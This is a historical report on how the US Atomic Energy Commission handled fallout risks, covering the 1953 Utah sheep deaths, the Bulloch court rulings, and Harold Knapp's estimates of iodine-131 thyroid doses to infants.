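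Scientists measured strontium-90 in bone in "sunshine units", each equal to one picocurie of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. The name came from Project Sunshine, a worldwide survey that the Commission began in secret in 1953, with Libby as a leading figure. The project collected human bones, many from stillborn babies and young children, often without telling the families why. The project's name was at first secret, so the unit probably did not begin as publicity. It was still too cheerful a name for a measure of radioactive material in children's bones, and scientists later changed it to "strontium unit". The amounts were small. The limit for workers was about 1,000 units, and the Academy reported in 1956 that some children had about a thousandth of the permissible amount, or roughly one unit.

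### Whether any dose was safe

Geneticists had mostly settled before the Second World War that there was no threshold dose below which radiation caused no mutations. Experiments with fruit flies showed that even small doses caused some, and that parents who seemed healthy could pass them on. In 1956 the Academy's genetics committee therefore wrote of radiation exposures that "from the point of view of genetics, they are all bad". Scientists still did not know whether small doses could also cause leukemia and other cancers.

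Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering that X-rays cause mutations, was the best-known scientist pressing the Commission to admit the genetic damage, though he did not oppose testing. In 1955 he submitted a paper on radiation and heredity for the United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in Geneva. The Commission, which selected the American papers, kept his off the programme. It at first let people think that the United Nations had rejected the paper, then admitted that it had made the decision itself. It said that Muller had mentioned the bombing of Hiroshima, which it considered out of place at a conference on peaceful uses. Muller went anyway and sat in the audience, where delegates gave him a standing ovation.

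The episode counts as suppression in the sense this report uses, because a reference to Hiroshima is not a scientific defect. The attempt was clumsy and rather ineffective, since Muller published the paper that autumn. Less than a year later, in the analysis for the White House, the Atomic Energy Commission staff judged Muller's views on the mutations a nuclear war would cause to be "in conformity with generally held views of geneticists".

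The Commission's staff noted that a survey of children born to survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had found no statistically significant increase in mutations, but added that the survey "did not prove in any sense" that there was no genetic effect. The following year, according to Lapp, a Commission official said publicly that bomb tests did not have "the slightest possible effect" on humans. By then, the staff had already summarised the Academy's contrary view for the White House.

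In May 1957 Edward Lewis, a geneticist who had studied under Sturtevant, published *Leukemia and Ionizing Radiation* in *Science*. He compared four groups exposed to radiation in very different ways: survivors of the atomic bombs, British patients given X-rays for arthritis of the spine, children treated with X-rays as infants for an enlarged thymus gland, and American radiologists. Lewis found roughly the same risk in each group, about two extra cases of leukemia a year for every million people who had received 1 rad. He thought the simplest reading was that risk rose in proportion to dose, with no threshold.

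On this assumption the number of cases is easy to calculate:

extra cases a year = number of people × dose in rads × 0.000002.

If all 170 million Americans accumulated 0.1 rad from fallout, the formula gives 34 extra cases of leukemia a year. A Commission official could honestly call one case per five million people a tiny risk, even though 34 people would become ill each year. If there is a threshold above 0.1 rad, there would be no extra cases. National statistics could not have shown which estimate was right, because more than 10,000 Americans died of leukemia each year and chance alone could change that total by about a hundred. For St. George, with about 5,000 people and perhaps 3 rads of gamma rays, the formula gives one extra case in roughly 33 years, not counting any caused by radiation from food and drink.

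Lewis's critics reasonably objected that most of his cases came from people who had received large doses, often hundreds of rads and often within a short time. Austin Brues, a physician at the Commission's Argonne laboratory, argued in 1958 that the data did not establish a straight-line relationship between dose and risk down to doses hundreds of times smaller. The body might repair damage done slowly, in which case the risk from fallout would be lower than Lewis estimated, or zero. Lewis could not rule this out, but his critics could not demonstrate a threshold below which radiation was harmless. The dispute returned in 1969, when John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin applied reasoning similar to Lewis's to the Commission's radiation limits.

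Lewis's paper appeared shortly before the Joint Committee opened hearings on fallout. Mazuzan and Walker describe how the witnesses disagreed about whether there was a dose below which radiation did not cause cancer, and how even a round-table discussion did not settle the dispute. The witnesses also disagreed about where fallout landed. Lester Machta of the Weather Bureau suggested that debris from the stratosphere fell most heavily on the northern temperate zones, including the northern United States. Libby doubted this but qualified his objections when Senator Clinton Anderson pressed him.

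Muller told the committee that the government should "admit the damage" and defend testing by weighing it against the alternatives. Libby came close to doing so. He said the risks were small and that the critical question was "Are they tolerable?", which science alone could not answer. He denied that the Commission had misled anyone. Chet Holifield, the congressman who chaired the hearings, supported building hydrogen bombs, but he concluded that the Commission's party line on fallout was to "play it down".

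### The officials' reasons

Fear of radiation could do harm. After the Academy's report in 1956, doctors complained that patients were refusing X-rays they needed. That spring the Norwegian government worried about radioactivity in the country's snow, and the American scientist John Harley analysed samples. The strontium-90 in the worst sample came to about a thirtieth of the limit for the general population. Atomic Energy Commission staff called the matter a public relations problem, because the agencies involved feared "possible panic" if people saw the results without understanding them. They agreed to handle the findings with extreme caution while Norway prepared its own announcement.

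The low figure supported their view of the hazard, and letting Norway speak first was ordinary courtesy to an ally. The fear of panic is harder to defend, because Mazuzan and Walker found no sign of panic or hysteria, even though 52 per cent of Americans in one poll thought fallout was a "real danger" by May 1957. The staff also recorded doubts about the "political leanings" of a Norwegian medical adviser who took the hazard seriously, although his politics had no bearing on the strontium.

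Competition with the Soviet Union was a stronger reason. The commissioners believed that falling behind in weapons would endanger far more people than fallout did, and Soviet tests were also a major source of fallout. The Soviet threat was a good argument for accepting some risk, but it did not affect how large the risk was. Foreign policy sometimes led other officials to hold back information that the Commission wanted to publish. After the 1954 accident in the Pacific, the Commission prepared a report on fallout from hydrogen bombs, *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*. Strauss pressed for early release, but Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and others objected. The report did not come out until 15 February 1955, by which time Lapp had worked out the pattern of fallout from a speech by Libby and Japanese data.

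The Commission could also point to real scientific uncertainty, and to the Academy's conclusion, in a study Strauss had requested, that fallout was not a major health hazard at the levels of the time. The evidence supported the Commission's statement that the average risk was small compared with other sources of radiation. It gave much less support to the claim that no harm was possible, since the same uncertainty meant that Lewis's estimate could be right. The Commission's medical advisers had urged frankness in 1954. Three years later, a Nevada farmer said of the Commission, "I wouldn't believe them on a stack of Bibles." Mazuzan and Walker credit the Commission with publishing a great deal of valuable data, but conclude that it consistently gave the data "the most benign interpretation" and damaged its own credibility.

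## What did the Commission do when sheep died downwind in 1953?

In the spring of 1953, ranchers around Cedar City, Utah, lost almost 4,400 sheep and lambs from flocks that had wintered near the Nevada Test Site. The Commission investigated, announced that fallout was not to blame, and defended that finding in court. A federal judge accepted the finding in 1956. In 1982 the same judge ruled that government officials had deceived him, but an appeals court reversed that ruling.

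### The flocks and the first investigators

The ranchers grazed their sheep on the Nevada desert in winter and walked them east in spring to shear and lamb near Cedar City. In 1953 two fallout clouds crossed this route. On 24 March the Commission fired Nancy, a 24-kiloton bomb on a 300-foot tower, and debris fell on the winter range. Debris from another test, Harry, fell around Cedar City on 19 May.

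Judge A. Sherman Christensen (1982) wrote in *Bulloch v. United States*, the ranchers' case, that 11,710 sheep were grazing between 40 miles north and 160 miles east of the site. Of these, 1,420 lambing ewes died, about 12 per cent, and so did 2,970 new lambs. Ranchers normally expected to lose 1 to 3 per cent.

The ranchers said the worst losses came between 1 May and about 25 May, so most of the animals died before Harry. If fallout killed them, it came mainly from Nancy, and they had been exposed to it at least five weeks before they died.

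Many of the sheep had reddened, peeling skin and sores on their faces, ears and backs. A local veterinarian with about 30 years' experience had never seen anything like it. Most of the affected lambs were stillborn, fully formed but about half the normal size, and the ewes had little or no milk.

*Downwind in Utah* (Kichas, 2015), an account by the Utah state archives, describes how two visiting veterinarians took their concern about radiation to George Spendlove, the state's health director. Spendlove asked the Public Health Service for help, and a joint team with the Commission began work on 5 June. By then the carcasses were gone, so the team could examine only survivors, which one of the owners had picked out because they had similar sores.

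Robert Veenstra, an Army veterinarian on the team, concluded that radiation was "at least a contributing factor". Robert Thompsett, who ran an animal hospital at Los Alamos under contract to the Commission, thought the sores matched burns on cattle near the first atomic test in 1945. He believed radiation, pregnancy, shearing and the long walk had together killed the sheep. He noted that one owner had moved his flock away in February, before the tests began, and had seen no such illness. Monroe Holmes of the Public Health Service drafted the joint report and gave radiation less prominence. According to Kichas, the Commission immediately classified the reports and did not show them to the ranchers.

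### How the Commission reached its finding

That summer the Commission sent a second team, with closer ties to the agency. It included Paul Pearson, head of the Biology Branch of the Division of Biology and Medicine, and Bernard Trum and John Rust, Army veterinarians in the Commission's agricultural research programme at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Kichas reports that they concentrated on malnutrition and had no contact with the first team. Stephen Brower, the county's agricultural agent, later recalled Pearson saying that the Commission could not risk setting a precedent by paying for the sheep.

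Members of both teams met at Los Alamos on 27 October and signed a short statement that the evidence weighed against fallout as the cause of the deaths. Veenstra, Thompsett and Holmes still had doubts. Christensen found that officials had manoeuvred Holmes into appearing to agree, and that Holmes then distanced himself from the statement in an internal Public Health Service report.

The Commission published its finding on 6 January 1954. Its *Report on Sheep Losses Adjacent to the Nevada Proving Grounds* relied mainly on evidence from the thyroid. Researchers at Hanford had been feeding iodine-131 to sheep since 1950. The Commission compared their results with estimates for the Utah flocks, based partly on iodine in the thyroids of surviving sheep. It gave the doses in reps, an older unit slightly smaller than the rad.

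| Sheep | Thyroid dose (rep) |
|---|---|
| Utah flocks, from Harry | 500 |
| Utah flocks, from Nancy | 1,500 |
| Utah flocks, maximum from both | 2,000 |
| Hanford, first changes visible under a microscope | 16,000 |
| Hanford, definite damage and a failing thyroid | 50,000 |
| Hanford, 480 microcuries a day for 43 days, outwardly healthy | 80,000 |

The Commission said the Utah sheep had received at most one-fortieth of a dose known to cause gross effects, comparing 2,000 rep with 80,000. Changes first appeared at 16,000 rep, however, which was only eight times the sheep's estimated maximum dose. That margin was still substantial, since the Commission had chosen assumptions meant to give maximum doses, and the survivors' thyroids showed no clear damage.

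The Commission also had a good argument that radiation had not caused the sores. Los Alamos researchers burned sheep with radioactive strontium, producing sores that looked much like those on the Utah animals. Under the microscope, however, the Utah samples lacked the damaged blood vessels and shrunken glands of the experimental burns. Fleece also protected the skin. It took 145,800 rep through the wool to do the damage that 25,000 rep did to shaved skin, and the Utah sheep were unshorn while in Nevada. The argument about fleece was weaker for faces and ears, which have little wool.

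The bone measurements were weaker evidence. The Commission found similar amounts of strontium-90 in affected and unaffected flocks. Veenstra later objected that strontium-89, a shorter-lived form, should have been about a hundred times more abundant in the animals, and that very few samples had been fully analyzed.

The Commission said in its press statement that the Public Health Service and the federal Bureau of Animal Industry agreed with its conclusion, and that Utah's health department had reviewed the report. It left out that Utah had not endorsed the report.

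A week later officials met the ranchers at the Cedar City fire house. According to notes kept with the Commission's report, Pearson answered a question about the cause with "We don't know what caused it". Brower pointed out that the fallout map showed some of the heaviest contamination in places without roads. An official replied that aircraft had surveyed those areas but that, as far as he knew, nobody had taken readings on the ground. James Terrill of the Public Health Service later complained of inconsistencies in the remarks the notes attributed to him, so their exact wording is uncertain.

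### Hunger, cold and disease

The winter had been unusually dry, the range was in poor condition, and the weather was exceptionally cold during lambing and shearing. Some surviving sheep had fatty livers, which can result from malnutrition, chronic illness or pregnancy disease. Underfed ewes also often have small, weak lambs and little milk. But investigators never identified an infection that explained the deaths. A rancher from nearby Parowan, who had suffered similar losses in 1952, said his sheep had been "mutton fat" that winter and had eaten the same supplement in other years without trouble.

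Holmes went back to the range in April 1954. He found that flocks on land with better grass, including one near Ely, Nevada, had not been affected in either year, as one would expect if poor feed was the cause. He also learned that some of the flocks affected earlier had developed bleeding mouths and sore noses that March, nine months after the last Nevada test. Fresh fallout could not have caused those sores, which makes it less certain that radiation caused the earlier ones.

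Holmes had no radiation meter with him. He recommended that experts survey the exact places where the sheep had grazed. The Commission contributed $25,000 to a nutrition study at Utah State Agricultural College. The study's planners considered it almost settled that radiation had not caused the damage. Holmes complained to a colleague that the study merely extended the college's earlier feeding research and was not designed to explain the 1953 losses.

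### The trial of 1956

Ranchers sued in February 1955. A local newspaper article, *Local Sheep Raisers File Suit With Govt. for Loss*, reported five suits claiming $176,964. The government argued that the law barred claims over discretionary decisions such as whether to test bombs. Judge Christensen let the case go ahead because officials might still have carried out the tests carelessly.

Trum, who was helping the government's lawyers, tried to bring the dissenting veterinarians into line. In March 1955 he wrote to Veenstra that he did not want to go into the case "divided within our own Corps", and then visited him for three hours. Veenstra drafted a reply on 7 April defending his opinion. He agreed that gamma rays from outside the body were negligible, but thought the Commission had put too much weight on the thyroid. Iodine-131 made up only about 0.1 per cent of the radioactivity the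 sheep had swallowed, and other substances might have irradiated their bone marrow. He added that the Hanford sheep had been healthy, while the Utah sheep were in poor condition.

Veenstra never sent this letter to Trum, although a government lawyer received a copy. The same day, he wrote another letter abandoning his position. At the trial, he nevertheless testified that radiation may have contributed to the sheep's deaths.

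Trum went further with Thompsett, sending him a "model letter" stating that Thompsett now agreed with the Commission. Thompsett signed it with minor changes. Kichas notes that Thompsett's animal hospital depended heavily on Commission money. The letter is strong evidence of suppression, as this report uses the term, because someone preparing the government's defence had written the scientist's statement that he had changed his mind.

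The government's written answers to the ranchers were also misleading. Asked whether any investigator had disagreed with the report, it replied that it knew of nobody who "now disagrees". Deseret News' *Justice Still Eludes Sheep Ranchers* (1990) quotes another question, about whether any of the sheep had shown abnormal radioactivity. The government answered "No", although the Commission had calculated the animals' doses from the radioactive iodine in their thyroids.

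Christensen wrote in his October 1956 judgment that officials had a duty to find out where the herders were and warn them, and had given no warning. But he accepted the experts' evidence that the largest possible dose was too small to hurt the sheep, and noted that the herders, dogs and horses with them had come to no harm. He therefore found that the ranchers had not proved negligence. He did not decide what had killed the sheep, saying in his oral decision that he was "not satisfied on the exact cause".

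### The fraud ruling of 1982

Congressional hearings in 1979 revealed files that the ranchers had not seen, and in 1981 they asked Christensen to reopen the case. He held a four-day hearing and ruled that the government had committed fraud on the court, misconduct serious enough to undo an old judgment. He found that officials had pressured witnesses, answered questions deceptively and withheld important evidence, and that at least one government lawyer had knowingly taken part. He found no broad conspiracy and no motive beyond protecting the tests.

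The most important evidence was a 1952 report by Leo Bustad, who ran the Hanford sheep experiments. When ewes ate 135 microcuries of iodine-131 a day, only one of their six lambs could stand and nurse unaided. Ewes that ate 240 microcuries a day for 450 days had nine lambs. Four were stillborn, and the rest were about half the normal weight. The ewes had too little milk. Holmes had described the Utah lambs in very similar terms.

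Bustad cited this work in the footnotes of a paper attached to the Commission's 1954 report. In the text, he wrote that the Utah animals had none of the radiation damage he had seen in the Hanford sheep. He later explained that the Commission had asked him to address only premature lambing. Christensen pointed out that the ranchers had lost about 20 premature lambs and more than 2,300 full-term ones.

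The government replied that the Hanford ewes had eaten far more iodine. By the Commission's figures, a sheep that ate 480 microcuries a day for 43 days took in about 20,600 microcuries and received 80,000 rep, or about 4 rep per microcurie. Bustad saw similar effects in lambs after as little as two months' exposure. At the same rate, two months' feeding at 135 microcuries a day would give roughly 31,000 rep, more than fifteen times the Commission's maximum for the Utah sheep. The ranchers' lawyers should have had a chance to present the resemblance to the court, but it implicates fallout only if the Commission's estimates were badly wrong.

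The Commission had put the sheep's gamma exposure at no more than about 5 R. Christensen concluded that information in one of its staff papers implied 30 to 100 R or more. He based this on readings of up to 4 mR per hour on the backs of sheep, which staff had reported without mentioning that they were taken 26 days after exposure. By the decay rule used earlier for St. George, the highest reading implies a total of about 33 R if the debris arrived five hours after the shot.

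That figure needs caution, because debris caught in a fleece is a poor guide to radiation over the surrounding ground. The investigators arrived in June, so they were presumably measuring Harry's fallout, which came after most of the deaths. But other papers also give reason to doubt the 5 R limit. One official proposed changing a 10 R spot on the map to 5 R to match the report, while admitting that "we have readings to confirm either figure".

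Christensen set aside the 1956 judgment and ordered a new trial. He expressly left the cause of death for that trial to decide.

### The reversals of 1983 and 1985

The new trial never took place because a panel of the federal appeals court in Denver reversed Christensen in 1983, and the full court did the same in 1985 by five votes to two. Seth (1985), in *Bulloch v. United States*, wrote for the majority that the ranchers had not proved fraud of any kind. In his view, their lawyers had access to all the data and witnesses in 1956 and chose how to use them. He also held that false statements or withheld documents do not by themselves amount to fraud on the court, which requires someone to corrupt the court's own work.

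Seth had a point about access, because the ranchers' lawyer had obtained Veenstra's and Thompsett's first reports from a Commission office before he sued. Seth also accepted the experts' view that the Utah lambs' resemblance to Bustad's meant little, because the Hanford ewes developed thyroid disease and the Utah ewes did not. He was less convincing when he wrote that nobody knew of "hot spots", small areas of much heavier fallout, until a test in 1957. The notes of the 1954 meeting record a discussion of such areas.

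Judge Monroe McKay dissented, joined by Judge Stephanie Seymour. He argued that the majority should not have replaced the trial judge's assessment of the witnesses with its own. In his view, the court should have asked whether officials had tried to make Bustad's findings harder to discover, even if a more diligent lawyer could have found them. The majority decided only whether there was enough proof of fraud to reopen the case, not what killed the sheep. The Supreme Court left the decision standing in January 1986.

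### What killed the sheep?

Harold Knapp, who had earlier estimated iodine doses from milk for the Commission, recalculated the sheep's internal doses for a congressional committee. *Sheep Deaths in Utah & Nevada Following the 1953 Nuclear Tests* (Knapp, 1979) addressed the gap that Veenstra had complained of. According to Christensen, Knapp concluded that fallout had clearly caused the deaths. Lynn Anspaugh of the Livermore weapons laboratory and a Dr. Murphy of the Battelle research institute then made their own estimates. They did not dispute Knapp's formula but used different values for the contamination, and their results tended to support the Commission.

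The disagreement was therefore about how much fallout was on the plants the sheep ate, which nobody had measured at the time. Hot spots could have exposed some animals to far more fallout than the Commission estimated. But hot spots explain heavy losses in one flock more easily than similar losses in many flocks spread over a wide area. Knapp's conclusion is possible, but he was more certain than the surviving measurements justify.

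The Commission told the public it was "evident" that radioactivity had not killed the sheep, but its investigators had not examined the animals that died at the peak of the losses and could not name the disease they blamed. Cold and poor feed probably killed many of the sheep. Fallout may have contributed, especially to the deaths of the lambs, but the evidence does not establish that it did. Arthur Wolff, the Public Health Service veterinarian who had measured radioactivity in the sheep's tissues, told a congressional committee in 1980 that the 1956 judgment was legally correct, but that he had never been convinced that radiation was not involved.

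## How did the Commission handle its own scientist's estimate of iodine doses to children?

In 1963 Harold Knapp, a scientist in the Commission's Fallout Studies Branch, estimated that infants in St. George, Utah, had received thyroid doses of more than 100 rads from iodine-131 in milk after the Harry test of May 1953. At the time of the test, the Commission had put the highest gamma exposure in the area at 6 roentgens. The Commission's safety office objected to Knapp's paper, and a special committee reviewed it. The Commission then issued the paper, and Congress printed it in the record of its hearings on fallout that August.

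### Why gamma readings missed the milk

The Commission judged a town's safety by people's exposure to external gamma rays, which did not measure the iodine a child swallowed in milk. A cow takes in iodine from a large area of pasture every day, and scientists of the time assumed that an infant's thyroid took up 30 per cent of the iodine the infant drank and held it in about 2 grams of tissue.

Knapp gave the example of fallout that arrives 12 hours after a test and produces a reading of 1 mR per hour. By the decay rule used earlier for St. George, a person in the open would eventually receive 5 × 12 × 1 = 60 mR, and Knapp assumed that people would receive about half of that, or 30 mR. A one-year-old drinking a litre of local milk a day would receive 1.6 to 7.4 rads to the thyroid, 50 to 250 times as much.

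The limit of 3.9 R therefore gave young children very little protection. Blumenthal, Commoner and colleagues (1963), who testified for a St. Louis citizens' group, the Committee for Nuclear Information, considered a pasture where radiation measured 87 mR per hour twelve hours after a test, which was just within the limit. They calculated that a small child who drank milk from that pasture could receive 175 to 1,200 rads to the thyroid. The standard for radiation workers was 30 rads a year.

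The Commission had a rule about food, written in February 1955 by Gordon Dunning, then in the Division of Biology and Medicine. An extract survives alongside a letter to Knapp from the Utah Department of Health (1963). Officials were to sample food, water and air where the open-field gamma total exceeded 10 R. Even there, Dunning recommended no limits on what people ate or drank, beyond advising them to wash leafy vegetables. St. George had an open-field total of roughly 3 to 6 R after Harry, so the rule would not have required anyone to test its milk.

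### Who already knew about iodine

The Commission's scientists knew that grazing animals took in iodine from fallout. In January 1954 the Commission published its estimate that the Harry test had given Utah sheep up to 500 rep to the thyroid, but did not go on to estimate the dose to children who drank milk from cows in the region. Soon afterwards Lester Van Middlesworth found iodine-131 in human thyroids from autopsies in Memphis, Tennessee, well over a thousand miles from the test site. Arthur Wolff, the Public Health Service veterinarian who had worked on the sheep, suggested that milk might be a major way iodine reached people.

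Dunning himself had published ways to estimate thyroid doses from fallout by 1956. His *Criteria for Establishing Short Term Permissible Ingestion of Fallout Material* listed the thyroid as one of the three organs that mattered most in the weeks after an explosion. But the Commission's calculations of thyroid doses assumed an adult with a 20-gram thyroid that took up 20 per cent of the iodine. An infant with a 2-gram thyroid and 30 per cent uptake receives fifteen times the dose from the same glass of milk.

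In October 1957 a fire at the Windscale reactor in England released about 20,000 curies of iodine-131. Milk from nearby farms contained up to 100,000 picocuries per litre, and the British authorities kept it off the market. The accident gave scientists in Britain and elsewhere detailed measurements of how iodine moved from grass to milk.

In a statement for the 1959 hearings on fallout, Edward Lewis, the geneticist who had estimated the risk of leukemia in 1957, estimated the thyroid dose to the average American infant and young child. He used measurements of iodine in fresh milk from June 1957 to September 1958. His work showed that an outsider could estimate thyroid doses from published milk data, and that young children were the group to worry about.

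The regular measurements did not show how contaminated milk was near the test site, because they covered commercial milk in a number of cities, which dairies had pooled from many scattered farms. Pooling gives a fair average, but it doesn't show the exposure of a child who drinks from the family cow. Nobody had published measurements of local milk around the Nevada site in the early 1950s, and the iodine had long since decayed.

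### Utah, July 1962

On 6 July 1962 the Commission exploded a buried 100-kiloton device called Sedan to test whether nuclear explosives were useful for excavation. The next day Robert Pendleton, an ecologist at the University of Utah, took students to measure natural radiation near rock formations about 20 miles from Salt Lake City. A large dusty cloud arrived, and their reading rose to 2 mR per hour, about a hundred times the normal level.

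Pendleton, Mays and colleagues report in *Differential Accumulation of I131 from Local Fallout in People and Milk* that Pendleton already had a network of 39 dairy farms for a study of other radioactive substances, so he could test milk quickly. On 15 July he found more than 2,000 picocuries per litre, and on the 16th he told the state health department. His team estimated that people had by then consumed only about 5 per cent of the iodine they would eventually take in from the July tests.

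The department waited until after 1 August to recommend that farmers in the worst areas give their cows stored feed and send contaminated milk to be made into other products. By then, people had consumed more than 80 per cent of the iodine. Few farmers kept their cows on stored feed for more than a day or two, and many switched to hay that had been lying in the fields when the fallout arrived, which was often worse than the grass.

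Pendleton and his colleagues defended the department, writing that it had no American precedent to follow and faced "considerable pressures from official and unofficial sources" against acting. The chairman of the Federal Radiation Council, which advised the President on radiation standards, had said that the Council did not recommend such measures in the circumstances. Though late, the department's action was the first official attempt in the United States to keep people from consuming food contaminated by fallout, according to Mays (1966), in *Thyroid Irradiation in Utah Infants Exposed to Iodine 131*.

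The doses were fairly small. A child drinking a litre a day would have taken in about 58,000 picocuries on average across the 39 farms, enough for a thyroid dose of 1 rad. At the worst farm the figures were 800,000 picocuries and 14 rads. Neighbouring farms differed widely, mostly because of what the cows ate. Two dairies serving Salt Lake City differed by a factor of more than thirty.

Official sampling could miss the worst places. A sample that a city health official took from a milk tanker on 13 August contained 2,300 picocuries per litre. According to the Utah Department of Health, inspectors then visited seven farms that they believed had supplied the tanker. The laboratory returned only two results, 30 and 150 picocuries, and samples from two other farms apparently went missing. The department later realised that the milk had probably come from different farms, near the village of Altonah.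 It had sampled two producers on that route and had no data for the other thirteen.

Most of the iodine in Utah's milk that summer probably came from Small Boy, a low-yield bomb that the Commission fired on 14 July. If iodine in milk halves every five days, 2,300 picocuries per litre in mid-August implies a peak of roughly 75,000 in the tanker's mixed milk. Knapp thought some rural milk had reached 200,000, or perhaps two to four times more. The highest level the Commission's off-site monitors had measured after Small Boy was 9,000.

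### From a gamma reading to a thyroid dose

For the 1962 tests, Knapp had gamma readings and milk measurements from the same places, which nobody had for the 1950s. If he could find the ratio between them, he could use the old gamma readings to estimate how much iodine had been in the milk.

He started with r₀, the gamma reading three feet above open ground 24 hours after the explosion. If monitors had taken the reading at another time, he adjusted it with the decay rule. The reading had to come after the cloud had passed, because the cloud could temporarily raise it about tenfold.

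Next he compared r₀ with the highest iodine level in local milk. His best data came from Small Boy.

| Place | Peak iodine in milk for each mR per hour at 24 hours (picocuries per litre) | Days for the level to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Alamo, Nevada | 25,000 | 5.3 |
| Caliente, Nevada | 92,600 | 4.5 |
| Kamas, Utah | 53,000 | 5.5 |
| Oakley, Utah | 59,000 | 5.3 |
| Snyderville, Utah | 67,000 | 4.0 |

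Knapp rounded the range to between 25,000 and 100,000. These ratios were not surprisingly high, since the British researcher R. J. Garner had estimated that the same amount of iodine on the ground could produce 160,000 picocuries per litre under the worst conditions in British farming.

Milk reached its peak about four days after the fallout arrived and then declined by half roughly every five days. To get a thyroid dose from this, Knapp used the formula

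dose in rads = 1.71 × 10⁻⁴ × L × T × f × I₀ / M

where

- L is the litres of milk the person drinks each day;
- T is the number of days the iodine in the milk takes to halve;
- f is the fraction of the swallowed iodine that reaches the thyroid, which he took as 0.3;
- M is the weight of the thyroid in grams, which he took as 2 for an infant;
- I₀ is a starting level of iodine in the milk, in picocuries per litre.

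I₀ is higher than any level a monitor would measure, because Knapp extended the declining curve back from the peak on day four to day two. He did this as a shortcut for including the milk people drank while the level was still rising. With a half-time of five days, the real peak is about 76 per cent of I₀.

Someone who drinks a litre a day from a supply whose iodine halves every T days takes in a total of I₀ × T ÷ 0.693, or about 1.44 × I₀ × T. Multiplying by f gives the amount that reaches the thyroid. Each picocurie that reaches a 1-gram thyroid delivers about 0.00012 rad before it decays or leaves the body, and 1.44 × 0.00012 is roughly the constant in Knapp's formula. A heavier thyroid spreads the same energy through more tissue, so he divided by M.

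For milk that peaks at 200,000 picocuries per litre, I₀ is about 264,000. The formula gives 1.71 × 10⁻⁴ × 1 × 5 × 0.3 × 264,000 ÷ 2, or 34 rads. This was Knapp's estimate for infants in the worst areas east of Salt Lake City in 1962.

### St. George after Harry

For 1953, Knapp started from a reading of 16 mR per hour, which monitors had recorded in the St. George milkshed 36 hours after Harry. He adjusted it to 27 mR per hour at 24 hours. Multiplying that rate by 25,000 and by 100,000 gives peak milk levels of 675,000 to 2,700,000 picocuries per litre. Even the lower figure is almost seven times the highest level reported at Windscale. With a half-time of five days, the formula gives an infant thyroid dose of about 115 to 460 rads.

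Knapp's March draft gives 76 to 380 rads instead, probably because he revised the reading from 21 to 27 mR per hour and forgot to revise the doses. Elsewhere in the draft he uses a rule of 3.6 to 18 rads for each mR per hour at 24 hours. By that rule, a reading of 21 gives 76 to 380 rads, and a reading of 27 gives about 97 to 490.

The range in the June version is 120 to 440 rads. Later users of Knapp's work quote a slightly narrower range of milk ratios, 26,000 to 96,000, which reproduces the June figures almost exactly.

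There were good reasons to doubt the precision of this estimate. Knapp applied ratios from a bomb on a 10-foot wooden tower to a bomb exploded nine years earlier on a 300-foot tower. He acknowledged that weapon design, particle size, rain, grass type and the amount of stored feed could all change the result. Different teams' gamma readings in 1962 also seemed to disagree by a factor of two or three.

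The assumed uptake may also have been too high. Pendleton's team measured iodine in 28 people on Utah farms and found an average uptake of 17 per cent, rather than the assumed 30. None of these people were infants, so the result may not apply to them, but if it did, the range for St. George would fall to about 65 to 260 rads. A baby fed powdered milk would have received almost none of this dose.

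Even with these doubts, the estimate remains far above the few roentgens the Commission had reported. The low end of Knapp's range for a child drinking fresh local milk would have to be four times too high for the true dose to fall below 30 rads, the annual standard for workers.

### Two estimates from outside

Besides Knapp, the St. Louis committee and Charles Mays of the University of Utah were each trying to reconstruct the old doses. Mays later wrote that he had not known about the other two efforts.

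| Estimate | Starting measurement for St. George | How it was linked to milk | Infant thyroid dose from Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapp, June version | Gamma reading in the milkshed | Ratios measured in Nevada and Utah in 1962 | 120–440 rads |
| Blumenthal and colleagues | Gamma reading | British data from Windscale and from feeding experiments | 100–700 rads |
| Mays | Radioactivity in the air | Comparison with air and milk in Utah in 1962 | 68 rads |

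Mays (1963), in *Estimated Thyroid Irradiation of Utah Infants Due to Nuclear Tests in Nevada*, used the simplest method. The air in St. George after Harry contained about 68 times as much radioactivity as the air in Salt Lake City during the 1962 tests. Those tests had given infants about 1 rad, so he multiplied by 68 to get about 68 rads. He warned that a single air sampler might not represent the surrounding area well. Depending on how he treated the 1962 data, his result could be 2.4 times as high or 40 per cent lower, giving a range of about 40 to 160 rads.

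Knapp and the St. Louis group both started from gamma readings by the Commission's monitors. If those readings were wrong, both estimates were wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Mays's figure is the better check because it came from a different instrument, and it overlaps with the lower part of Knapp's range.

The St. Louis group also looked beyond St. George, examining 189 readings from 31 tests between 1952 and 1958. The possible dose to a child exceeded 100 rads in 15 cases by their lower estimates and in 50 by their higher ones. They estimated 150 to 950 rads for Hurricane, a town near St. George, and 5 to 40 for Troy, New York, after the rainstorm of April 1953. These doses were for a hypothetical child who drank fresh milk from cows grazing where the reading was taken, and in some of those places there may have been no such child.

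The group pointed out that the Commission required a licence to handle iodine-131 above a certain concentration. Milk from farms near the test site sometimes exceeded that concentration, so under the rule the farmers needed a licence to handle it.

Nobody knew how much harm such doses would do. In his 1966 paper, Mays used a British estimate of 35 thyroid cancers over a lifetime for every million infants who received 1 rad. For the 565 infants in Washington County, which includes St. George, Knapp's doses implied two to nine cancers. The number would be below one if iodine-131 was only a tenth as effective as X-rays at causing cancer, as one experiment on rats suggested, and zero if the doses were below a threshold for causing cancer.

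*Implications of Iodine 131 in Fallout*, a paper from a trade body, the National Dairy Council, concluded that exposures "many times the guide levels" would probably not cause more disease. That view was defensible for the milk of 1962, but it is harder to apply to St. George, where Knapp's estimate was roughly 200 to 700 times the dose from a year's milk at the official guide level.

### The review inside the Commission

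Knapp's superiors knew about his work well before he finished it. An archive entry for *Harold Knapp memorandum to Charles L. Dunham, September 13, 1962*, records that he sent Dunham, the head of the Division of Biology and Medicine, a report on radioiodine marked for official use only. The entry for *Charles L. Dunham memorandum to Harold A. Knapp, October 24, 1962*, records that Dunham wrote back about average and above-average thyroid doses to American children. Knapp dated his full draft 1 March 1963. He dated the next version 1 June and sent it to the assistant general manager for research five days later.

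The Division of Operational Safety responded quickly. Dunning, by then its deputy director, completed an 18-page critique, listed in the archive as *Gordon M. Dunning memorandum to Nathan H. Woodruff, June 14, 1963*. That day Woodruff, the division's director, sent Dunham only a set of technical comments "extracted" from the memorandum. Three days later, in *Comments on "Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids"* (1963), he enclosed the whole document and endorsed all of it. Dunning had presumably raised other matters too, since Woodruff could separate out the technical comments.

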